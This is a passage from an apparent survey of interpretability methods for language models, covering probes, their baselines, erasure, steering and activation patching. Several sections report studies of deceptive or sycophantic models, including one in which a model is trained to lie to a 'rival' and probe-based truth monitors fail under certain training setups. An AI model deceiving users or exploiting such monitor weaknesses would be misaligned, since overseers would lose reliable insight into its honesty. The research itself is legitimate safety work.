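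| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real and random tags | Code length, real and random tags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (words without context) | 93.7% and 96.3% | 163 and 267 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% and 91.9% | 85 and 470 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% and 89.4% | 103 and 612 kilobits |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the description length for the random tags was 64% longer. The trained probe also needed more hidden units for the random tags (214 and 137 in its two layers, against 33 and 49 for the real ones). Across ten probe designs, accuracy at layer 0 was misleading in eight, while description length ranked the two tasks correctly in all ten.

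### Untrained networks and word counts

Another baseline is a network that has learned little or nothing. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones. A part-of-speech probe on the first contextual layer still reached 95.7% accuracy, against 97.8% with the trained weights and 91.3% on the word vectors alone. Randomly mixing in neighbouring words evidently supplies much of the context that tagging requires. Description length separated the networks more clearly, at 273 kilobits for the random one and 209 for the trained one. It was not decisive for coreference, which concerns whether two phrases refer to the same thing. At the second layer, the variational code was slightly shorter for the random network, but the online code was shorter for the trained one.

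Testing a probe on random labels or random networks doesn't rule out that it detects a correlate of the label. Random labels break the link between activations and the property, but also the link between activations and everything correlated with the property, so a probe that detects only a correlate can still be highly selective. It therefore seems too strong to take high selectivity, as Barez and colleagues do, as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the target property.

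*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports that a probe for ten emotions reached 63.6% accuracy at layer 11, compared with 10% for guessing and 10.6% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. But a classifier that used only weighted word counts from the text (TF-IDF) reached 54.6%. Most of the probe's advantage over guessing was therefore available from the words themselves.

Activation probes improve on word counts more for some properties than for others. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a sentiment probe transferred between models scored 0.97 AUROC against 0.83 for word counts, which miss the meaning of phrases such as "not bad". For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that word counts from the responses came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the activation probe for Gemma and within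 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, applied this kind of baseline to probes that predict an answer before the model starts writing it. The baselines used features of each question, such as its wording, subject and length. On Qwen3-1.7B, the probe predicted whether the answer would be correct only 2.4 percentage points better than the strongest baseline, which is within the variation between test folds. The advantage was larger for distinguishing upcoming refusals from wrong answers, at 7.4 points on Qwen and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B. The correctness margin also varied by model, reaching 21 to 25 points for Llama 3.2 3B on two other sets of questions. Small margins are weak evidence here because Kazei compares the best of 29 layers with the best of four baselines.

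A probe can detect errors in a text from the activations of a model that did not write it. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), four "observer" models read answers written by other models, and linear probes on the observers' activations detected hallucinations (here, content that the source material does not support) with an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894. This is convenient for detection, but it also means that a similar score from the writing model's own activations would not establish that the model had special access to its own errors.

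### Can activations contain more than the text?

Pimentel and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection. They argue that a probe should estimate the mutual information between a property T and a representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the activations. The model computes its activations from the sentence S, and processing cannot add information, so I(T; R) cannot exceed I(T; S). If different sentences always produce different activations, which is almost certain with long lists of real numbers, one could in principle recover the sentence from its activations. The activations then contain exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does.

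Researchers should therefore use the most accurate probe they can find, however large. A probe's average prediction loss is never lower than H(T | R), so a better probe gives a tighter estimate of it. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning a task and finding that the activations encode it.

Pimentel and colleagues tested how much context adds by comparing BERT, an early Google language model, with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. BERT gave higher estimates for parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, its advantage was at most about 12%. Some part-of-speech estimates were negative, which the theory rules out, so they must reflect imperfect probes.

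The theorem is correct, but mutual information does not measure how much easier a model has made it to extract information. The words "The city of Paris is in France" determine whether the statement is true, so in the information-theoretic sense the sentence contains its truth value. So do the activations of an untrained network that keeps sentences distinct. Extracting the truth value still requires knowledge of geography. A trained model can supply that knowledge and represent the result so that it can be recovered with a single weighted sum of activations.

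The usual reply to the objection is that a probe measures how easily information can be extracted, not how much exists. Pimentel and colleagues accept this as an alternative interpretation and urge researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously. Voita and Titov's description length is one way to do so. But ease depends on what is doing the extracting, and a model's later layers are not linear probes, so they may be able to use information that a linear probe misses. They also don't necessarily use the information it finds.

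### Accuracy in new domains

Researchers usually test probes on new examples from the same dataset. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) tested linear probes this way on four benchmarks and three models and reported AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000. Scores like these often don't carry over to other data.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, trained a linear probe on RAGTruth, a collection of model answers based on supplied material. With Llama-2 7B, the probe scored 0.795 on RAGTruth but only 0.514 on the SQuAD questions. The composition of RAGTruth probably explains much of the higher score. One of its three tasks, turning structured data into prose, led to hallucinations in 86% of cases, compared with 52% and 46% for the other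 two. A rule that flags every answer from that task scores 0.712 without examining the answer. Within the separate tasks, the linear probes scored only 0.64 to 0.69.

Sentence form can cause similar errors in a probe. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on affirmative sentences at layers 4 to 10 were nearly perfect on other affirmative sentences, but had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". A probe that responded only to whether the city and country belong together would produce this result. Probes trained on the same sentences at middle layers handled both forms. They did less well on harder tasks. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on statements about five cities, while one trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82.

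Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, on a wider range of statements. Their probes scored above 0.95 within each domain and transferred well among definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to match a user's stated belief, and did equally badly when the user had asked for false statements. A probe trained on all domains together worked well on each, so Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists even though training on one domain may not find it. But a single direction can combine several narrower cues, so the joint result alone doesn't show that the model has one common notion of truth.

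Even perfect transfer to new topics leaves some doubt about what a probe measures. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography separated lies from honest answers about science and history without error. But each domain had only 12 facts, and *Rift* warns that the probe may have detected a surface structure common to the lies in all three.

### A truth probe that appeared to fail

A truth probe's failure also does not prove that the model hides the truth or no longer represents it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) presents a constructed counterexample, in which a probe works on honest answers but falls below chance after the model has learned to deceive.

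In Jayabahu's game, the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival:

| Listener | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In conversations with allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical, so training on these conversations alone produces the same probe whether the researcher labels the examples by truth or by prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". In conversations with rivals, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer add up to 1.

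Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth when tested on conversations with rivals, and hence 0.994 for the answer the model was trained to give. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for the truth on the same activations. The truth was still decodable, but the first probe could not have learned to separate it from the prescribed answer, because the two were always the same in its training data.

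Retraining a probe for each condition can cause similar confusion. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B various instructions to deceive rivals. For one version, a probe trained on that version and one trained on another version both classified new conversations with allies perfectly. On the same conversations with rivals, the first probe scored 0.080 and the second scored 0.986.

These results do not show that earlier probe failures had the same cause, and Jayabahu does not claim they do. The mixed training set was about twice as large and included labelled lies, which may not be available to someone monitoring a model that has not yet been caught lying. The probe may also have detected a stored copy of the bit, since the prompt states it. In another version, Gemma had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers. The mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers,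 which is evidence against simple copying, but no model in that version deceived reliably.

### From a probe score to a single output

Suppose a refusal probe beats the random-label and text-only baselines, works on new kinds of prompts, and was trained on data that separate refusal from its likely correlates. If the probe gives a high score before the model writes anything and the model then refuses, we can say that the activation resembled those that usually precede refusals, and that the refusal was predictable from that layer and position, at the error rate measured on similar prompts.

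How much confidence to place in a probe's result depends on how common the property is. Suppose a probe flags 90% of answers with hallucinations and 10% of answers without them. If 35% of all answers contain hallucinations, a flagged answer has an 83% chance of containing one. If only 10% do, the chance is 50%. *Grounding Probes* reports a practical example. The probe's probabilities were well calibrated across a collection in which 34.9% of answers contained hallucinations. But for two models with hallucination rates near 10%, its F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of hallucinations it catches, fell to about 0.40.

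Even a perfect probe score would not show why the model gave its answer. In Jayabahu's main experiment, the model lied in every rival conversation, although a probe could read the true bit in all of them.

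## Does the model use what a probe can read?

Suppose an activation has only two parts, a and b, each either +1 or −1. The model answers "yes" if its output logit is positive and "no" if it is negative, and the logit depends only on a:

logit = 3a

In 95% of texts b has the same value as a, perhaps because both respond to the same words. A probe that reads only b therefore predicts the model's answer correctly 95% of the time. But setting b to zero or reversing its sign changes no answers. Reversing the sign of a changes every answer, and setting a to zero gives a logit of 0, which favours neither answer.

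A probe can decode the answer from b, but the model uses only a. In a real network nobody can see this from a formula, so researchers change the activation and see what happens to the output. They mostly erase whatever the probe detects or push the activation along the probe's direction. Both tests can fail to detect information the model uses, and erasure can also make unused information look used.

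### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased grammatical properties from BERT's activations and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. Their erasure method starts with a linear probe for the property. If w is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, the method subtracts the part of each activation that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w · h)w

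The probe now gives every text the same score. Another probe might still find the property in the remaining directions, so the method trains a new probe, removes its direction too, and repeats this until a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Each round removes one direction per label of the property.

Removing many directions could reduce accuracy regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. In a second control, they added the correct label back after the erasure as a short extra vector and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovered, they took the recovery as evidence that the missing label could account for the loss.

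In the main experiment BERT could see the word it had to predict, and it was right 94% of the time before any erasure.

| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
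| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Phrase beginnings | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Phrase endings | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes detected phrase boundaries well, but erasing that information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the damage from erasure, though six properties are too few to say much about the relation in general.

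Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations, parts of speech and names all matter for word prediction, but for grammatical relations this goes beyond the evidence. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random ones did nearly as much damage as removing the ones chosen to erase grammatical relations. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the target word blanked out, which is closer to how BERT was trained, accuracy fell from 57.0% to 4.7% for both the random and the chosen dimensions, and by their own rule an equal effect is no evidence that the model uses grammatical relations.

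The evidence that BERT uses parts of speech is much stronger. When the word was masked, erasing the broad categories reduced accuracy to 33.3%, compared with 54.6% after erasing random directions. The errors also fit the expected pattern. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns, where knowing the category narrows the choice much less. In some sentences, BERT's predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final". In 12,700 places that called for a determiner, a conjunction or punctuation, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times after it.

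The result for phrase boundaries applies only to the end of the network, where the erasure took place. BERT might have already used that information in earlier layers. When Elazar and colleagues erased phrase boundaries at earlier layers, with the target word blanked out, word prediction worsened most when the erasure was in the middle of the network, around layers 5 to 7.

### When erasure removes the wrong thing

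Erasure depends on the probe that guides it, and Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that the probe will often point in the wrong direction. If another feature is correlated with the target property, the probe may give weight to both. Kumar et al. prove that this can happen even when the probe could be perfectly accurate using the right feature alone.

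A small change to the toy model illustrates the problem. The logit is still 3a, and b still has the same sign as a in 95% of texts, but b now has size 1 in those texts and size 3 in the others. A researcher who wants to erase b trains a probe to predict its sign. A probe that reads only b would always be right, and the closest texts would be at a distance of 1 from the boundary between the two labels. A probe that reads a + b is also always right, and every text is about 1.41 from its boundary. Kumar and colleagues assume training that favours the widest margin, as logistic regression does in the long run when the labels are separable, and such training produces the probe that reads a + b.

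Removing that direction turns (a, b) into ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2). In the 95% of texts where a and b are equal, both parts become 0, and so does the logit. The model can then only guess in those texts, even though the removal was meant to erase b, which the model never used.

Neither of the controls in amnesic probing would detect this problem. Removing a random direction would usually do less damage than removing a + b, because a + b contains the information the model uses. Supplying the sign of b and retraining the output layer would restore every answer, because a can be inferred from b in the texts where the activation is now empty. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the model had been using b. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge a version of this weakness, noting that the restored label may let the model make up for the loss of unrelated properties.

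Kumar and colleagues tested erasure on four datasets, including sentiment analysis and a task in which a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another. As the erased property became more correlated with the task, erasure removed more of the information the task required, until the classifier was no more accurate than chance. If the classifier did not use the property before erasure, erasure either made it less accurate or caused it to start using the property.

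Erasure can also remove too little. The method of Elazar and colleagues removes only what a linear probe can find, while later layers can use information in other forms. With the target word visible, they erased information about broad parts of speech from each of BERT's first seven layers, one layer at a time. Probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. A model's performance could therefore stay the same after erasure because later layers recovered the property, even if the model uses it.

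### Complete and selective edits

How serious these problems are in practice depends on how far an edit changes its target and how much else it disturbs. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call an edit complete if it fully changes the target property and selective if it leaves other properties alone. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, the gap between real and random labels, is a different quantity.)

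The experiments used sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT has to choose between "locks" and "lock". Each edit targeted the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and was meant to preserve the number of "keys". Separate validation probes were used to check each edit. They were trained on data in which the two properties were independent, so that they would not mistake one for the other.

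If an edit should turn a singular subject into a plural one, its completeness is the probability that the validation probe then gives to "plural". If an edit should remove the subject's number altogether, the ideal probability p is 0.5, and

completeness = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

Selectivity starts at 1 and falls as the validation probe's probabilities for "keys" move away from their original values. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an edit that does nothing scores badly despite being perfectly selective. The best settings at BERT's final layer gave these results:

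| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (the erasure method in amnesic probing) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (another linear erasure method) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep (linear change to the opposite value) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (nonlinear change to the opposite value) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Stronger edits were generally more complete but less selective. INLP's completeness of 0.33 means the validation probe still gave one of the two numbers a probability of about 83% on average. AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but pushes the activation to the other side of their boundaries instead of projecting it onto them.

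AlterRep also provides strong evidence that BERT uses the grammatical number a probe can read. BERT normally chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time. At most settings of AlterRep, its accuracy fell to nearly zero, which means it matched the verb to the altered number instead of the real one. General damage to the model would have left accuracy nearer 50%, because there were only two verb forms to choose from.

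The low scores for removal may partly reflect how Canby and colleagues measured it. In English, a subject noun such as "boy" is either singular or plural, so removing number left the validation probes to classify activations unlike any in their training data. Selectivity was also measured on only one other property, so the edits may have disturbed others. Still, the comparison limits Kumar and colleagues' objection, which applies most strongly to linear removal and less to edits that replace one value with another. Even among those edits, no method was reliable in every layer. Nonlinear methods did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in the last three.

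### Edits that worked as predicted

The best-known success of this kind involves the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network on sequences of moves, without giving it the rules or any picture of the board. Probes could then read from its activations which squares were empty and which colour occupied each of the others. When the researchers edited the activations until the probes indicated a different disc on a chosen square, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board.

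This is a demanding test because changing one disc makes particular moves legal and others illegal, and a general disturbance would be unlikely to produce the right set. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could reach, which the network could not have memorised. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later found that labelling discs by colour had hidden a simpler structure. Linear probes were poor at reading whether a disc was "black" or "white" but good at reading whether it was the "current player's disc" or the "opponent's disc", and adding vectors along the directions for these second labels was enough to change the predicted moves.

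Truth directions are another positive case. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2024) studied Llama 2 models that had to label statements as true or false. Adding a truth direction to the activations of false statements made the models more likely to label them true, and subtracting it from those of true statements had the opposite effect. A direction computed as the difference between the average activations of true and false statements classified statements about as well as one taken from the weights of a logistic probe, but it had more influence on the output.

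That may seem odd, since a better direction for reading might be expected to be better for steering too. But the two tasks differ. Take an activation with parts u = t + n and v = n, where t is the property (+1 or −1) and n is unrelated variation that affects both parts. A probe can read t perfectly as u − v, so its direction is (1, −1). Suppose the model's logit is

3(u + v) = 3t + 6n

The model uses t, though noisily. Adding the probe's direction to the activation raises u by 1 and lowers v by 1, which leaves the logit unchanged. The difference between the average activations for t = 1 and t = −1 is (2, 0), and adding that difference raises the logit by 6. A researcher who steered only along the probe's direction would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use t.

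### Steering during training

Three preprints from 2026 tested probe directions on openly available models with at most 14 billion parameters, which are small or mid-sized by current standards. Their results are less encouraging than the successes with Othello and truth.

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, used Pythia, a family of models whose developers also released copies saved during training. The experiment covered six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000. For each of four kinds of task, Xun trained a probe, added a vector of length 1 along its direction at a single layer, and measured the change in

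score = logit(correct answer) − highest logit of any other token

The result is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the probe direction's effect differed from the average effect of random directions of the same length.

The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every size from step 1,000 onward, but steering had little effect. Its z-score was between −2 and 2 in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint. In four early checkpoints it was below −2, meaning that pushing toward the correct answer made that answer slightly less likely, and in one case it was above 2. These exceptions are weak evidence, because about two of 48 scores would fall outside that range by chance if they followed a normal distribution. The largest effect was 0.016 logits, enough to change the odds between two tokens by 1.6%.

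At the start of this period, the model probably did not use what the probe could read. A probe could separate the two labels almost perfectly, but the 12-billion-parameter model's own answer scores separated them with an AUROC of only 0.524, barely better than guessing. A label that is readable so early in training may also be recoverable from simple features of the prompts, much as a probe on an untrained network could largely recover the parts of speech that were readable from ELMo.

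By the last checkpoint, the same model's answer scores had reached 0.909, so the relevant information was now affecting the output. Steering along the probe's direction still had no clear effect. This null result therefore cannot mean that the model didn't use the information. The information may have reached the output along a different direction, as in the example with u and v, or from other layers and positions that the edit didn't change.

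The added vector may also have been too small to have an effect. At the last checkpoint of the largest model, the typical size of the activation along the probe's direction was 2.16, more than twice the length of the added vector. Xun replies that the effects stayed flat at every strength tested. That makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule out an effect at higher strengths. Xun claims only that a direction good for reading may not be good for steering, not that steering is impossible. A smaller replication on two sizes of another model family, OLMo-2, showed a similar but weaker pattern.

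### A truth probe split into features

A probe's direction may also combine features the model uses with features it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues examined this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026). They gave the model factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it wrote "True" or "False". Their truth probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 at layer 20.

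They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations at that layer into 16,384 features. If feature i has direction d(i) and activation f(i), its contribution to the probe's score is approximately

f(i) × (w · d(i))

They ranked the features by the size of w · d(i), which measures how closely a feature aligns with the probe but ignores how active the feature is. They also ranked them by a gradient-based estimate of how sensitive the difference between the "True" and "False" logits was to each feature. The top 100 features in the two rankings shared only 12, though chance would give fewer than one.

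Tiwari and colleagues then subtracted the contributions of selected features from the activation. Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that were high only in the probe's ranking flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The gap shrank when they ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested on the other half, where removing the shared features flipped 12.2% of the answers and removing the probe-only features flipped 8.5%. The shared features should have some advantage anyway, because they were chosen partly for their estimated effect on the answer.

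A comparison of equal sets of 16 features adds to the picture:

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest gradients | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The most effective set of features was chosen by how active each feature was as well as its alignment with the probe, without using the gradient ranking. So the failure is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Alignment alone predicted poorly which features mattered, but the probe's score predicted this well when combined with activity. *Much Easier Said Than Done* reports something similar for four image-recognition networks, where the units that probes picked out overlapped only weakly with those whose removal did damage.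 A combination of selectivity and average activity predicted the damage better.

The probe's whole direction also affected the answers. Removing it at layer 20 flipped 18.1% of them, so the model used something along that direction at this layer, though most answers stayed the same.

The direction of the flips matters as well as their number. In a test with 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. This is partly because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but 12% of its "True" answers flipped, compared with 4% of its "False" answers. Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, which implies that about 74 of the 90 flips made a correct answer wrong. Most of the affected statements must therefore have been true ones that the model had called "True". This fits the interpretation that the features carried evidence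 of truth, which supported the answer "True". It does not show that they produced the deception, and Tiwari and colleagues do not claim that they did.

### A direction for giving in to the user

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction behind a common form of sycophancy, in which a model answers a factual question correctly but switches to a wrong answer when the user objects. They tested eight Qwen and Llama models on 568 questions with several kinds of objection. They compared activations just before a model switched with activations just before it kept its correct answer, always on the same question, so that the direction wouldn't just separate hard questions from easy ones.

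They decided in advance that a direction was usable only if its AUROC on questions left out of the fitting was at least 0.70 and also beat shuffled labels. Only the three models with 7 billion parameters or more passed. They then removed the direction at every layer in three models and counted how often a correct answer became a wrong one:

| Model | AUROC | Answers reversed before removal | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
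|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 (failed) | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 (passed) | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 (passed) | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

Removing the direction from Qwen2.5-7B prevented about a quarter of the reversals, and the model did not avoid answering instead. The effect has not appeared in a second model. The comparison used a rejected direction in a smaller model, which is weaker evidence than removing random directions from Qwen2.5-7B would have been.

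Aamir and Bin Adil argue that the quality of a probe predicts whether its direction matters, since removing the direction had an effect only in the model whose probe passed most clearly. Three models are few for such a claim, and the intervals weaken it further. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes a reduction of 4.8 points, the effect found in the larger Qwen model tested, so the direction could matter just as much in both. The Llama result is more informative because its interval excludes an effect of that size. However, the intervention software made Llama repeat itself in 13% of conversations, whether or not the direction was removed. Qwen2.5-14B could have tested the pattern, since its direction passed with a score of 0.720, but Aamir and Bin Adil postponed that experiment because of a spending limit.

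The failure in Llama also leaves open whether the model represents capitulation in some other way, since removing one linear direction would miss a property spread over several directions or encoded nonlinearly.

### Used but hard to read

Information can influence the output even when a probe has trouble finding it. Suppose a and b are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and a later layer multiplies them to produce a logit of 3ab. A linear probe on a and b with its boundary at zero predicts the logit's sign no better than guessing, but flipping the sign of either a or b always reverses the logit's sign.

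Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a less clear-cut example in a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. They trained it to count one to ten black shapes on a grid. Then they used activation patching to copy a shape's activation from one image to the same position in another.

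For instance, one image contained shapes A and B, while another contained only A. If A's activation represented only A, copying it from the first image into the second should make no difference, since A was already there. But in the middle layers, this copy changed the network's count from 1 to 2, and the reverse copy changed it from 2 to 1. A's activation evidently carried something about the rest of the image, although linear probes recovered the total count poorly from such activations.

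In the last layers the relation was reversed. Probes read the count from the patches containing shapes with over 90% accuracy, but copying those activations no longer affected the answer. Probes could also read the count by the middle layers at a special summary position, from which the network produces its final count, but copying the activations there changed the answer only in layers near the end. Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers the network was still writing new information into that position, which would overwrite the copied value.

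The patched activations may not have contained a count. When the original image had three shapes, copying the activation of one of them into an image containing only that shape raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. Something like a signal that other shapes were nearby would explain this better than an exact total. If so, the probes were trained to predict the wrong property, since their target was the total. They also had only about 750 training images, though that was enough in the last layers.

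Elazar and colleagues found a related result in the language model BERT. They masked the target word and erased part-of-speech information at different layers. Erasing it around layer 3 and at layer 12 hurt word prediction most, but probes could read parts of speech accurately only toward the last layers. A researcher who picked the layer with the most accurate probe would have missed the effect around layer 3.

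## When does changing an activation establish a cause?

Activation patching, which Huang and Chang used on images of shapes, also helps researchers find which parts of a language model contribute to an answer. It inserts activations from a real text the model has processed, rather than erasing a property from an activation or pushing it along a probe's direction. But the output can change as expected for the wrong reason, or stay the same even though the altered part mattered.

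### One patch, step by step

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the procedure with prompts about landmarks. In the clean run, a researcher gives the model "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome", and saves its activations. A contrasting run uses a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "The Louvre is in". The researcher then repeats the contrasting run but overwrites one activation, say the output of one MLP at one position, with its value from the clean run. The model computes the rest of the run using the new value, and the researcher checks whether the answer has moved from "Paris" toward "Rome".

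*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) defines the effect of a patch as the gap in performance between the contrasting run and the patched run. A common measure of performance is the logit difference, here logit(Rome) − logit(Paris). Suppose it is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the contrasting run and 2.5 in the patched run. Dividing the gap by the whole difference between the two original runs gives

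restored share = (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75

The patch restored three quarters of the difference. "Paris" was about 7 times as likely as "Rome" before the patch, and "Rome" was about 12 times as likely as "Paris" after it.

Shares for different activations don't have to add up to 1, because later activations contain the effects of earlier ones. Patching the final residual stream at the last position always restores the full effect, since the model computes its logits from that vector. A high share late in the network is therefore little evidence of where the model found the answer.

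A patch can also increase the restored share by doing damage. If it only removed the preference for "Paris", the logit difference would rise from −2 to 0 and the restored share would be 0.33, although nothing about Rome had been restored. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately. They still prefer logit differences to probabilities, because a component that adds 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability.

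Patching finds different things depending on which prompts are compared. Comparing "The Colosseum is in" with its Italian translation locates information about language, while comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" locates the choice of which fact to recall. If the prompts are about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden as leaders of countries, patching will miss any component that only signals that the answer should be a country, because that component does the same thing in both runs.

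### Restoring an output and breaking it

Copying clean activations into the contrasting run tests which of them are sufficient to restore an answer. Copying in the opposite direction, from the contrasting run into the clean one, tests which activations the model needs to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two tests are not mirror images. They imagine a component C that affects the output and depends on two earlier components, A and B:

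| How C works | Parts found by restoring one at a time | Parts found by breaking one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | C | A, B and C |
| C needs either A or B | A, B and C | C |

If C needs both A and B, restoring A alone does nothing because B is still wrong. Breaking A alone also does nothing if either one is enough for C, because B is still right.

They give another hypothetical example, in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". When the contrasting prompts are random words, breaking shows that the model needs the head and the neuron as well as both words. Restoring identifies only the neuron. The neuron still depends on the head, but its value saved from the clean run already reflects the information the head copied.

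### Testing a proposed algorithm

Patching can show that a component matters without showing what it computes. An interchange intervention is the same kind of swap, but researchers first propose an algorithm and use it to predict the result. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. The proposed algorithm adds the first two and stores their sum in a hidden unit. For the input (1, 3, 5) that sum is 4, and for (4, 5, 6) it is 9. If the network works this way, copying the unit's value from the second run into the first should change the first run's output from 9 to 14 (9 + 5).

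If every such swap gives the predicted output, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that its variables have the same effects as the parts of the network matched with them. Real networks rarely pass perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps with the predicted result. Testing swaps is stricter than checking answers, since a network can add correctly every time and still fail. The score depends on which swaps the researcher tries, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory does not specify them.

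A variable need not have a neuron of its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, describe a small network that answers "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its first layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, so each of its two hidden neurons holds a mixture of both, and it answers "true" if

h(1) + h(2) − 1.8 > 0

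For the input (0, 1), the hidden values are about −0.34 and 0.94, and the answer is "false". If the first neuron stored the first input, copying its value from a run on (1, 1) should change the answer to "true". The copied value is 0.60, and 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 is −0.26, so the answer is still "false". The network does store the two inputs separately, but along directions that are rotated relative to the neurons. Copying the value along the first of these directions from the (1, 1) run gives hidden values of 0.60 and 1.28. The total is then 0.08, so the answer changes to "true".

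Distributed alignment search looks for such directions automatically. For a single direction v of length 1, the swap is

h′ = h(base) + (v · h(source) − v · h(base)) v

The method leaves the network unchanged and uses gradient descent to find the rotation for which swaps most often give the output the algorithm predicts. A variable may occupy several directions, in which case the method swaps them together.

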